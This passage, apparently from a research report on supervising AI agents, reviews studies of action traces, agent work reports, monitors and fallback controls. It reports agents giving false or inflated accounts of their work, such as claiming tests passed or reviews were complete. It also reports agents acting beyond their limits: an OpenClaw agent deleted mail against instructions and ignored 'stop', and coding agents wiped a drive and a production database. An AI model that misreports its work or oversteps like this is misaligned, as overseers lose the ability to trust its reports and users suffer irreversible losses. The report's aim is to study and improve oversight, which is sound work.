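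If people ignore this, the user becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, absorbing the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Good provenance can make this worse, because the record includes the user's click, with a time and a signature, but may omit the company's decisions about how to word the prompt and where to put the button. A fairer record would include the versions of the prompt, the model and the rules in use.

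One could reply that someone must have final authority, and AP2 gives it to the user. If approvals didn't count, users could disown any purchase they regretted, and ride companies couldn't safely accept an agent's booking. That is a good reason to treat the two-second approval as binding between the user and the ride company, which sent a car in good faith. It doesn't settle who should pay for the assistant's mistake, because the user could owe the ride company $48 and still have a fair claim against the company that made the assistant.

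Nothing forced this user to answer in two seconds, so the design isn't entirely to blame. Someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the day, or with a taxi waiting, would have less real control and a stronger case for blaming the design. The record should therefore count as proof that the user authorised the booking, but not that the mistake was their fault.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires records and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. As Zhang summarises it, Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, Article 14 requires that people can oversee them, including by intervening or interrupting, and Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. Organisations that use these systems must also make sure the people overseeing them are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

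These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems used in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
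- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

If a high-risk system was on the market before the date that applies to it, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have separate arrangements.

General consumer assistants are not on that list of areas, so an assistant that tidies an inbox and books a car is probably not high-risk. The classification can depend on use, though, so an employer who used similar software to screen job applicants would probably be using a high-risk system.

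The EU AI Act's disclosure rule does apply to consumer assistants. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. That doesn't give the airport user a record of who changed the pickup to 5:15. Under the Act, the company that makes the assistant can probably decide whether to keep one.

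## Explanations and action traces: whether they help people find errors

A complete record of the airport booking is little help to a user who can't find the mistake in it. Most agents instead show users an action trace, a shorter record that lists the agent's steps and often includes reasons and screenshots. In the most direct test so far, a redesigned trace made people more confident and perhaps faster, but it didn't help them catch more errors.

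### Four things a screen can show

An interface can show what the agent did, why the agent says it did it, what evidence supports the result, and what the agent assumed. For the airport car, these might be:

| Shown | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Ordered a car for 6:50" | whether 6:50 is the right time |
| Stated reason | "Your confirmation email gives the departure as 9:40" | whether the email is still correct |
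| Evidence | the email itself, and the booking in the ride account | whether other evidence contradicts it |
| Assumption | "The airline hasn't changed the time since March" | whether that is true, and what else the agent assumed |

Suppose the airline sent a second email in April that moved the flight to 8:55. The stated reason is true, because the confirmation gives 9:40 and the agent relied on it. But it doesn't help the user judge the booking, because the agent would have given the same reason without the April email. The stated assumption would also be the same in both cases, but it at least tells the user what to check.

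### What people missed in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that several of the researchers had helped build. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. Ordinary users would probably find the agent's action traces at least as hard to check as these participants did.

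In the first study, participants had the agent do three jobs at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The trace showed the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Among finished attempts, the person and the agent together produced wrong results for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

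Most of the aquarium errors came from small choices the agent made during the run. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed but still didn't reach the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't qualify for the Washington resident discount. Only two people noticed, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

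The failed pizza order shows a different problem, an inaccurate log. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log showed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only when something seemed wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can't catch an invented price that looks real.

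### Three ways to summarise a run

The second study tested shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished runs and decided whether each result was correct. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main steps and their order.
- **Citation** gave a short written justification with links to screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements the answer had to meet, whether it met them, and the assumptions behind it.

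| Summary | Right verdict on wrong results | Right verdict on correct results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the summaries. The participants' comments make the ranking more believable, though, because people who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart encourages people to judge the result by the process, but an agent can visit the right sites in the right order and still misread a price.

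People particularly liked the assumptions, and one praised the specification for showing what the agent had been unable to find. But they felt lost without an account of how the run unfolded, and went back to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other two displays. The eight participants who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace first on average, although people in the first study had missed a lot when using it.

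### Faster and surer, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full trace with the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unclear, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the matching step and screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged four results with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the results were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, and participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

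| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all tasks | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all tasks | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

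The effect sizes are roughly differences in standard deviations. People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds sooner with the new interface, but the interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Only the rise in confidence among people who missed an error has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does.

The accuracy figures slightly overstate the new interface's benefit. The reported averages work out to participants catching 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct results that people rejected when using the ordinary trace.

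People's confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right. With the ordinary trace, people who wrongly accepted a result were much less confident on average (3.64) than people who rightly accepted one (5.05). With the new interface, the averages were nearly equal (4.82 and 4.71), so low confidence no longer signalled a mistake. These averages rest on only 11 missed errors per display, so the pattern needs a larger test.

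The green ticks may be partly to blame, as the researchers suspect. They prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement still got a tick if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. People checking a purchase at home would be less likely to redo the task.

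### When the agent's own account is wrong

A tick that repeats the agent's account will be wrong whenever the account is wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for real users. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the session records or went beyond what they supported. Of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, 69% had overstated the success of the work.

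In one of these cases, a user's program kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and explained that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. But the code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did, so it created no tables. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

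Some agents report actions they never took. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that declared "All tests pass" after a session in which it had only read and searched files.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single line of a file counted as reading it. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

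The researchers designed the five review tasks to be demanding and warn against applying the rates to other work. Booking one car takes far fewer steps, so an agent has less to skip. But the errors came from widely used products, and neither broken tools nor trick instructions caused them.

A model writes its report as new text, and nothing in that process forces the text to match what the tools returned. Training may also push models to report success. Smyth and colleagues write that OpenAI said in 2025 that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They think similar pressure could explain their own results, but they didn't test this.

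An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions because no log contains the real reason. A model may write out its reasoning before it answers, and users naturally assume that this reasoning produced the answer. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) showing that such reasoning can omit what drove the answer. An assistant could therefore say it chose a ride company for its price when the deciding factor was a prominent advertisement. The 2026 studies discussed here mostly test agents' claims about their actions and results, so they can't show how often agents misstate their reasons.

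Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and then reported on the work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a supervision interface should focus its checks on claims of success.

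### Check the outside system

If the assistant reports that the car is booked, the interface should check the ride account and show the user what it finds. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for risky agent behaviour, gives similar examples. In one, an email tool returns an error but the agent reports sending the message. In another, an order stays in draft but the agent reports submitting it. Checking the sent folder would expose the first mistake, and checking the order page would expose the second. Checking the cart would have exposed the missing pizza item.

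In *AgentSWE*, this kind of comparison found errors in 13 of 33 runs, where the logged effects, the state of the system or the output files contradicted what an agent had claimed. Checking the log alone is not enough, because an action can finish without leaving the system in the intended state. For example, the ride company may accept a request at 20:15 and then fail to find a driver.

The check also has to reach the live system. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, adapted from a public report, in which a connection test passed because the software reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. Looking at the screen again, as the TaskVM prototype does, avoids this.

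Checking the outside system is less useful when the user asked a question. No account or cart holds the right answer to "How much would we save at the aquarium?", so the closest check is to open the price page. Users also can't rely on this check to reveal a bad choice that the agent carried out properly. The 6:50 car would appear in the ride account exactly as the agent reported it, and the user would still miss an 8:55 flight.

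### Finding choices that nobody mentioned

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark for detecting choices like these. They look for decisions that an agent made by itself without anyone telling the user, and that affect the task's goals, its limits or the meaning of its results. Such a decision is not necessarily a mistake. For example, leaving incomplete records out of an analysis may be reasonable, but it changes which people the results describe.

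The benchmark tests monitors, which are AI models that read another agent's work and flag decisions for the user to check. It has three parts, each with 100 software examples:

- **Missing requirements:** The researchers deleted 484 conditions from task documents. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer specify.
- **Silent changes:** They made 500 changes that passed the existing tests but contradicted the documents, such as scoring answers by similar meaning instead of exact match. The monitor has to find them.
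- **Real objections:** They collected sessions in which a user later objected to an agent's decision. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision and cite evidence for it.

On the real objections, eight models working from the raw record scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the right decision. They cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. The paper's own method, which groups each request with the actions and replies that followed, raised these ranges slightly, to 0.28–0.52 and 37–61%. Longer records were harder. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of records to 42% in the longest third.

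False alarms are also a serious problem. In a separate test, half the sessions contained a decision that deserved the user's attention. With the new method, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of those sessions but also 84% of the others. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions with such a decision and 16% of those without one. If one session in ten contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would raise about five correct alarms and 14 false ones per hundred sessions, and a user would have good reason to stop reading the alarms.

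The models ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so they might do better at higher settings. But the instructions in the main test told them that every session with a real objection contained a decision to find, which a monitor in normal use wouldn't know.

Checking what an agent has claimed seems easier than finding choices it didn't mention, since software has no claim to start from when a choice goes unmentioned. Yang, He and colleagues' detector compares each claim in a report with the session's records, and it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. Simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims scored about 80%.

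These scores measure what software can find. They don't show that people who read its warnings would judge the work any better, and the study of green ticks gives some reason to doubt that they would.

### Accountability or reassurance?

The case for explanations is that they support accountability by giving people something specific to challenge. A parent who reads "assumed you are not a Washington resident" can object at once and quote the line in a complaint. Some participants in the second study found faults by checking the agent's process or assumptions, much as the scientists did in Passi and Singh's fruit-fly case. An explanation that doesn't help a hurried user may still help an expert who investigates a complaint a month later.

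The opposing argument is that an explanation can discourage people from complaining at all. A user who has missed an error and feels sure of the result has no reason to ask anyone to investigate. If the error surfaces later, the company can reply that the user saw the assumption on screen and accepted it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

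For a user making a quick check, the evidence favours the second view, though it comes from 12 people and one agent. None of these studies tested whether explanations help with a later complaint. The most defensible design probably shows assumptions and evidence from the outside system prominently, and keeps the agent's reasons available for anyone who wants them.

Better measurements could show whether a display informs people or merely reassures them. Studies should report how many wrong results people catch and how many correct ones they reject, because a single accuracy figure can rise even when people catch no more errors. They should also compare people's confidence in their right and wrong verdicts. Useful information should widen the gap between the two, while reassurance alone will raise confidence in both.

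Participants should have to name the fault, since they could guess whether a result is wrong and be right half the time. Researchers could also show the same wrong result with two equally fluent explanations, only one of which contains the information needed to find the error. If both raise confidence equally and neither helps people catch the error, the explanations are only reassuring them. To test accountability, researchers would also need to have participants who find an error take the explanation to someone who can correct the result or refund the money, and record whether that person does so.

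## Fallback: stopping, taking over, undoing and failing safely

Finding a mistake in an agent's work is useful only if the user can still do something about it. In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to settle the costs of a weekend away with friends. The assistant emails the group a summary, deletes the draft cost sheet and pays Ben $200. The user then sees that the assistant used the wrong sheet and that they owed Ben only $20.

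### Six kinds of fallback

- **Pause** holds the agent where it is. It starts nothing new but can carry on later.
- **Stop** ends the run.
- **Takeover** passes the remaining work to a person.
- **Rollback** puts things back as they were before the agent acted.
- **Compensation** is a new action that makes up for an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund.
- **Safe default** is what the software does if something fails or nobody answers.

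Pause, stop and takeover affect only what the agent hasn't done yet. Pressing "stop" now would prevent further payments, but the friends would still have the wrong email and Ben would still have the $200. For those, the user needs rollback or compensation, or a safe default that had applied earlier:

| Effect | Rollback | Compensation | Safe default if the user had ignored a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
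| Email sent to the group | impossible, since the friends have copies | send a correction | keep it as a draft |
| Cost sheet deleted | restore it from the bin, if it is still there | rebuild it from receipts | leave the file alone |
| $200 payment settled | impossible from the user's side | ask Ben to return $180 | don't pay |

### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions

Yang and colleagues, who built the TaskVM prototype, sort an agent's actions into three classes. The user can fully undo a reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form. A compensatable action has a lasting effect outside the agent, but a second action can counteract it, as when a cancellation message follows a mistaken notice. The user can neither undo nor counteract an irreversible action, such as deleting an account's archives or settling a payment. The compensatable class comes from database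 research on long jobs that no single command can undo, where each step has a matching step to counteract it.

The classes are not entirely fixed. A deleted file can be recovered until someone empties the bin. A settled payment is irreversible in this scheme, but Ben may well return the money if the user asks. Compensation often depends on another person's goodwill, so a label such as "can be refunded" should also include who has to agree.

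The way an agent carries out an action can also make it harder to undo. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache. The agent deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, took a member who had never dealt with it or its user off a waitlist and couldn't restore their place.

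Wang and colleagues conclude that designers can't simply add an undo button afterwards, because an action can be undone only if the agent left something to restore. If a product relies on a recycle bin for recovery, the agent must not have permission to bypass or empty it.

### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026, an agent deleted mail from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Alignment is the field of making AI systems do what people intend. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can take instructions through chat apps. It is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about the incident, with a description of her screenshots.

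| Step | What happened | Which model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | The agent worked well on a small "toy" inbox | Permission: it could already delete mail, and only her instructions held it back |
| Request | She asked for suggestions on her real inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to" | None: she had stated her intent clearly |
| Compaction | The software condensed a conversation that had grown too long, and her instruction dropped out | Intent: the agent no longer had her condition |
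| Deletion | The agent ran commands to trash old mail that wasn't on a keep list | Permission: no software blocked the commands |
| 6:00 PM | She asked what was going on | Provenance: she could see commands, but not that her condition was missing |
| 6:01 to 6:03 PM | She told it to stop three times, and it carried on | Fallback: her messages did not stop the run |
| End | She ran to her Mac mini and ended the process there | Fallback: the working control was in another room |

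The compaction step is Yue's own diagnosis, and none of these accounts includes a technical log to confirm it. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds. But the commands in the screenshot refer to "trash", and Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover some.

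Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The trial on the toy inbox had lasted weeks and earned her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The trial was a reasonable precaution, but it could not have revealed this fault. The toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the trial showed only that the agent obeyed an instruction it still had.

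Yan cites the incident as evidence that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit, and that a person may intervene too late. A permission enforced outside the model, requiring the user's approval for each deletion, would have remained in force after the compaction. Her expertise as an alignment director made little difference once the deletions began, because her phone gave her no more control over the agent than a beginner would have had.

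According to 3DTested, readers later told Yue that the plain message "stop" is a hard-coded command in OpenClaw. If they were right, her messages may have failed because she wrote "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". A frightened user shouldn't have to guess the exact wording. A stop button that acts directly on the software running the agent would avoid the problem, provided it appears on every device the user can use to give the agent work.

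### Who gets there first

To prevent permanent damage, the user has to finish four things in time:

notice + understand + decide + act < time until the effect is permanent

Suppose an agent starts deleting one message per second from an inbox of 5,000 (all numbers in this example are invented). The user takes 60 seconds to notice, 60 to understand what is happening, 15 to decide and 45 to reach a control that works, or 180 seconds in total. If each deletion is immediately permanent, the user loses 180 messages.

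Now suppose each message waits in a bin before it disappears for good, and the user can restore whatever is still there. The number lost is

lost = rate × (user's total time − delay)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of the whole inbox. With a two-minute delay, the user loses 1 × (180 − 120) = 60 messages. The last column shows what happens to someone who doesn't look at the inbox until four hours later.

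| Delay before deletion is permanent | Lost if the user stops it after 3 minutes | Lost if the user stops it after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 5,000 |
| 2 minutes | 60 | 5,000 |
| 10 minutes | 0 | 5,000 |
| 24 hours | 0 | 0 |

A ten-minute delay fully protects a user who is watching but doesn't help one who is out. Designers should base the delay on how long users take to notice a problem, because people delegate work largely so that they can look away. Making the stop button faster to reach would save at most 45 seconds here.

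Real agents can be much faster than this one. In one incident described by Wang and colleagues, a coding agent running in the Cursor editor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains but that also allowed deletion. Participants in Yang and colleagues' user study were sitting in front of the screen and still took a median of more than a minute to intervene, so paying closer attention would not let people stop an agent that fast.

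Designers can also limit how much an agent does before it has to check in. If the software had paused the agent in the invented example after 20 deletions, the user would have lost at most 20 messages, even after four hours. Each pause adds a prompt, though, and people may approve it without reading it.

Delays don't suit every action. Holding an email for ten minutes is usually harmless, but a ride company can't hold a car for a day while the user decides. Someone deleting private photographs may want them gone immediately. The delay also has to be outside the agent's control, or an agent trying to free up space might move files to the bin and then empty it.

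### Cancelling what the agent was about to do

When a user types "stop" into a chat, the model may have to interpret the message like any other text. TaskVM instead sends a pause to the software that runs the agent. That software halts the run after the current step, so a click already under way still finishes.

A subtler problem arises if the user changes the task while the agent is planning its next action. Suppose the airport assistant is about to confirm a 6:50 car when the user changes the pickup to 6:30. The confirmation could still go out and book the old time. TaskVM prevents this by numbering each version of the task, which Yang and colleagues call an epoch. If the assistant planned the 6:50 confirmation in epoch 4, the user's edit starts epoch 5, and TaskVM discards any unsent actions from epoch 4. It can't recall actions it has already sent.

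If the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM works out a recovery plan from its record of completed actions. It reverses what it can by operating the applications, for example by clearing a form, and makes up for other effects with new actions, such as a cancellation note. Before acting, TaskVM shows the user a preview of the steps it would restore, which also marks the effects it can't automatically make up for. Anything the user can't undo, such as a settled payment, appears as a locked item with a badge.

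In the shared weekend example, that preview might include options to restore the cost sheet and draft a correction to the group, and show that the $200 can't be recovered automatically. The user would then know to call Ben. With an ordinary "undo" button, they could think the money was on its way back.

In an automated test with 36 tasks, TaskVM stayed within the pause and stop limits every time. It restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that required it. Two ordinary agents restored nothing in their 3 and 5 trials, but neither had a restore command. The comparison therefore mainly shows that such a command is useful. TaskVM met every condition in 21 of the 36 tasks, against 18 and 17 for the other agents, and took about 2.2 times as long as the better of those two. In a separate set of 18 harder variants, it failed only in a rollback task, where a timing conflict blocked the recovery.

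### More control felt, no more corrections made

Yang and colleagues then tested the interface with 37 people, mostly university students and researchers. Each person did three tasks with TaskVM and three with a chat interface that showed the agent's screen live. In every task, the agent began work across several applications, and then something unexpected happened, such as a simulated colleague changing a record. The participant had to correct some details without disturbing others. The researchers replayed recorded runs so that the agent behaved the same way with both interfaces.

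| Measure | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the intervention point | 12 of 35 | 12 of 35 |
| Correct by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Median time to intervene | 85.3 s | 65.7 s |
| Rollbacks | 17, by 11 people | 4, by 2 people |
| Felt able to recover from problems (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |

Participants felt more in control with TaskVM and trusted it more. Both differences are statistically reliable, but the difference in time is not. About two thirds of the interventions were wrong when the researchers first scored them, and nearly half were still wrong at the end, whichever interface people used.

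The two interfaces had matching success rates, but nobody succeeded with both. By the end, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, and one with neither. If success with one interface had no bearing on success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what individual participants did. It could also come from the schedule of tasks, since 19 people started with TaskVM and 18 with the chat, almost the same split. Whichever explanation is right, the equal rates can't show that the two interfaces are equally good. Yang and colleagues treat them only as a check that neither interface offered easier chances to intervene.

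The rollbacks are better evidence that people want the feature, because 13 of the 17 took place outside the two tasks that asked for an undo. But the participants were steering a recording, so we can't tell from the study whether those rollbacks would have repaired anything. The combination of higher ratings and no evidence of repair resembles the result for redesigned action traces, which made people more confident but didn't help them catch more errors.

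Fourteen participants came back to try TaskVM with a working agent on tasks they chose themselves. Four traced failures to the agent, which got stuck in a loop of retries, for example. Two asked for automatic checkpoints wherever a failure was likely, which would help people who don't think to save their place until they need it. In the first study, the participants who later returned had found TaskVM much less demanding than the chat, while the others had found the two about equal, so the returning group's enthusiasm is a poor guide to what most users would think.

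### Little between full delegation and shutdown

Wang and colleagues' taxonomy of 695 incidents includes these problems among its 12 kinds of failure, and an incident can count as more than one kind. High autonomy means that the agent took the lead between points of human involvement.

| When | Failure | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
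| | They can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | They can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond what they delegated | 261 | 91 |
| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices before the error spreads | 152 | 38 |
| | Someone notices but has no time to act | 60 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop it or hand over fails | 42 | 17 |
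| | Nobody can undo or repair the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| | People come to depend on the agent | 54 | 5 |

Of the 60 incidents in which someone noticed a problem but had no time to act, 54 involved high autonomy, compared with about a third of all incidents. This fits the race calculation. However, the agents in the high-autonomy cases also tend to be newer, and journalists may be more likely to report dramatic deletions.

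The incidents also suggest that users can hand over a task or shut the agent down, but can do little in between. When a design tool from Figma kept producing copies of Apple's Weather app, the company disabled the whole feature. A man in Germany couldn't stop his Alexa speaker from blasting music at 2 a.m. while he was out, so his neighbours called the police, who went into the flat and unplugged it. Yue, too, regained control only by leaving the interface she had been using to direct the agent and running to her computer.

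This finding needs some caution, because a control that works leaves no incident to report. Most of the agent products Wang, Li and Tian examined let users set boundaries, so intermediate controls exist, at least before the agent starts. The gap seems widest during the run, when the user has learned something the original settings didn't cover.

For an inbox, useful intermediate controls might include "keep sorting but delete nothing" and "hold outgoing mail for ten minutes". A journalist who wanted a list of cheap eggs asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find some, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A control that limited the agent to reporting what it found would have helped him. Such controls let users act on a small doubt without giving up the rest of the work, which may make them more willing to intervene early.

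### If nobody answers

At 6:40 the driver cancels, and the airport assistant asks whether to order another car. The user is in the shower. The assistant can wait for an answer, proceed without one, or return to an earlier safe state.

Waiting is the right default for most of an inbox, because old newsletters do no harm overnight. Yan's permission software similarly asks the user before running an action if a rule is missing or it can't confidently classify the action. If several rules apply, it applies the strictest. If a request to delete something expires unanswered, the agent should treat it as refused. Treating it as approved would make the prompt only a warning, and the user would have to hurry back to prevent the deletion.

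For the car, waiting can do more harm than acting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 15-minute wait raises the chance of missing the flight by 40 percentage points and that a new ticket costs $300. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.4 × $300 = $120. A replacement car costs $52, and if the user has already arranged a lift, cancelling the car costs at most $10. The assistant should order the car, because the permission allows rides up to $60 and a mistake would be cheap to correct.

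The case is harder if the only car available costs $95, which exceeds the limit. The assistant should stay within the limit, even though ordering the car still looks worthwhile on the same numbers and many users would be grateful. If the agent could exceed the limit whenever it calculated that it should, the limit would only be advice, and the calculation may also rest on a misread flight time. The assistant should instead use whatever else it is allowed to do, such as phoning the user, looking for a train, and preparing the $95 booking so that one tap confirms it.

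That could still mean a missed flight. The best remedy is for the user to set a rule the night before, such as "If I don't answer within five minutes, spend up to $100 to get me there." The assistant could suggest this rule when it books the first car, since drivers often cancel. Nobody can write a rule for every emergency, but designers can identify the common ones and have the assistant ask about them while the user has time to think.

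Retreating suits a job that the agent has left half done. Suppose an assistant cancels Tuesday's meeting, finds no free room on Wednesday and asks the user what to do. If it waits for an answer, the guests have no meeting. Restoring Tuesday's meeting is better, but the guests have already received a cancellation and will now get a second notice, so the retreat compensates for the cancellation rather than undoing it. If the assistant had looked for a Wednesday room before cancelling, Tuesday's meeting would have stayed in place even if the user never answered.

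## Whether people notice faults in agent work that looks finished

A user can stop an agent or undo its work only after noticing that something is wrong, and a faulty result often looks just like a good one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers working with a coding agent failed to fix 43 of 71 hidden faults and were usually confident that the work was right.

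### Three senses of oversight

People use the word "oversight" for at least three things, which Dissanayake and colleagues define and measure separately:

- **Perceived oversight** is a person's own view of how carefully and successfully they checked the work. The researchers asked people to rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what the person visibly does to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, running a test or asking a question.
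- **Effective oversight** means that the checking found the fault and the person corrected it.

Suppose the airport assistant books a car for Saturday when the flight leaves on Friday. The user checks the price and pickup address in the confirmation, then asks the assistant whether everything is in order. The assistant says it is, and the user feels sure of the booking. The user made three checks and would rate them highly, but the oversight was ineffective because none of them compared the booking date with the ticket.

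### Faults that passed the checks

The experiment had 36 participants with at least basic knowledge of Python programming. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a silent fault, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

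Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when they fixed the fault and 4.12 when they didn't, so it barely indicated whether a fault remained.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 for the faults people fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't fix. Sixteen people fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings didn't show which people checked more carefully, because different people use the scale differently. Product designers might therefore learn more by asking users "Did you check this as carefully as usual?" than "Are you sure?"

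The researchers also recorded participants' gaze, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished the fixed faults from the missed ones. Pauses in typing were a better indicator. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the fault, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't, perhaps because they had stopped to read and think. Software that treated constant activity as a sign of careful supervision could therefore give higher ratings to people who were missing faults.

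### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What happened in those that got no further |
|---|---|---|
| Received faulty work | 71 | 6 relied on the automatic checks alone |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | 23 checked only in general terms |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 checked for a different problem |
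| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | 4 failed to repair it |
| Repaired it | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more faults without following this path, at least one of them by reading the code.

One task shows why a sensible check can still miss. The program had to work out what each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored the refunds as well. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

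| Test | Correct total | Faulty program's total |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The second test checks a real requirement, but the faulty program passes it because cancelled charges should be ignored. Only the third test reveals the fault. The person running it must realise that $50 is wrong, correct the code and retest it.

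Nine of the 12 people who had this task fixed the fault. In another task, the program merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended, and only one of 12 people fixed that fault. Average confidence differed little between the first task (4.50) and the second (4.08), despite the large difference in success.

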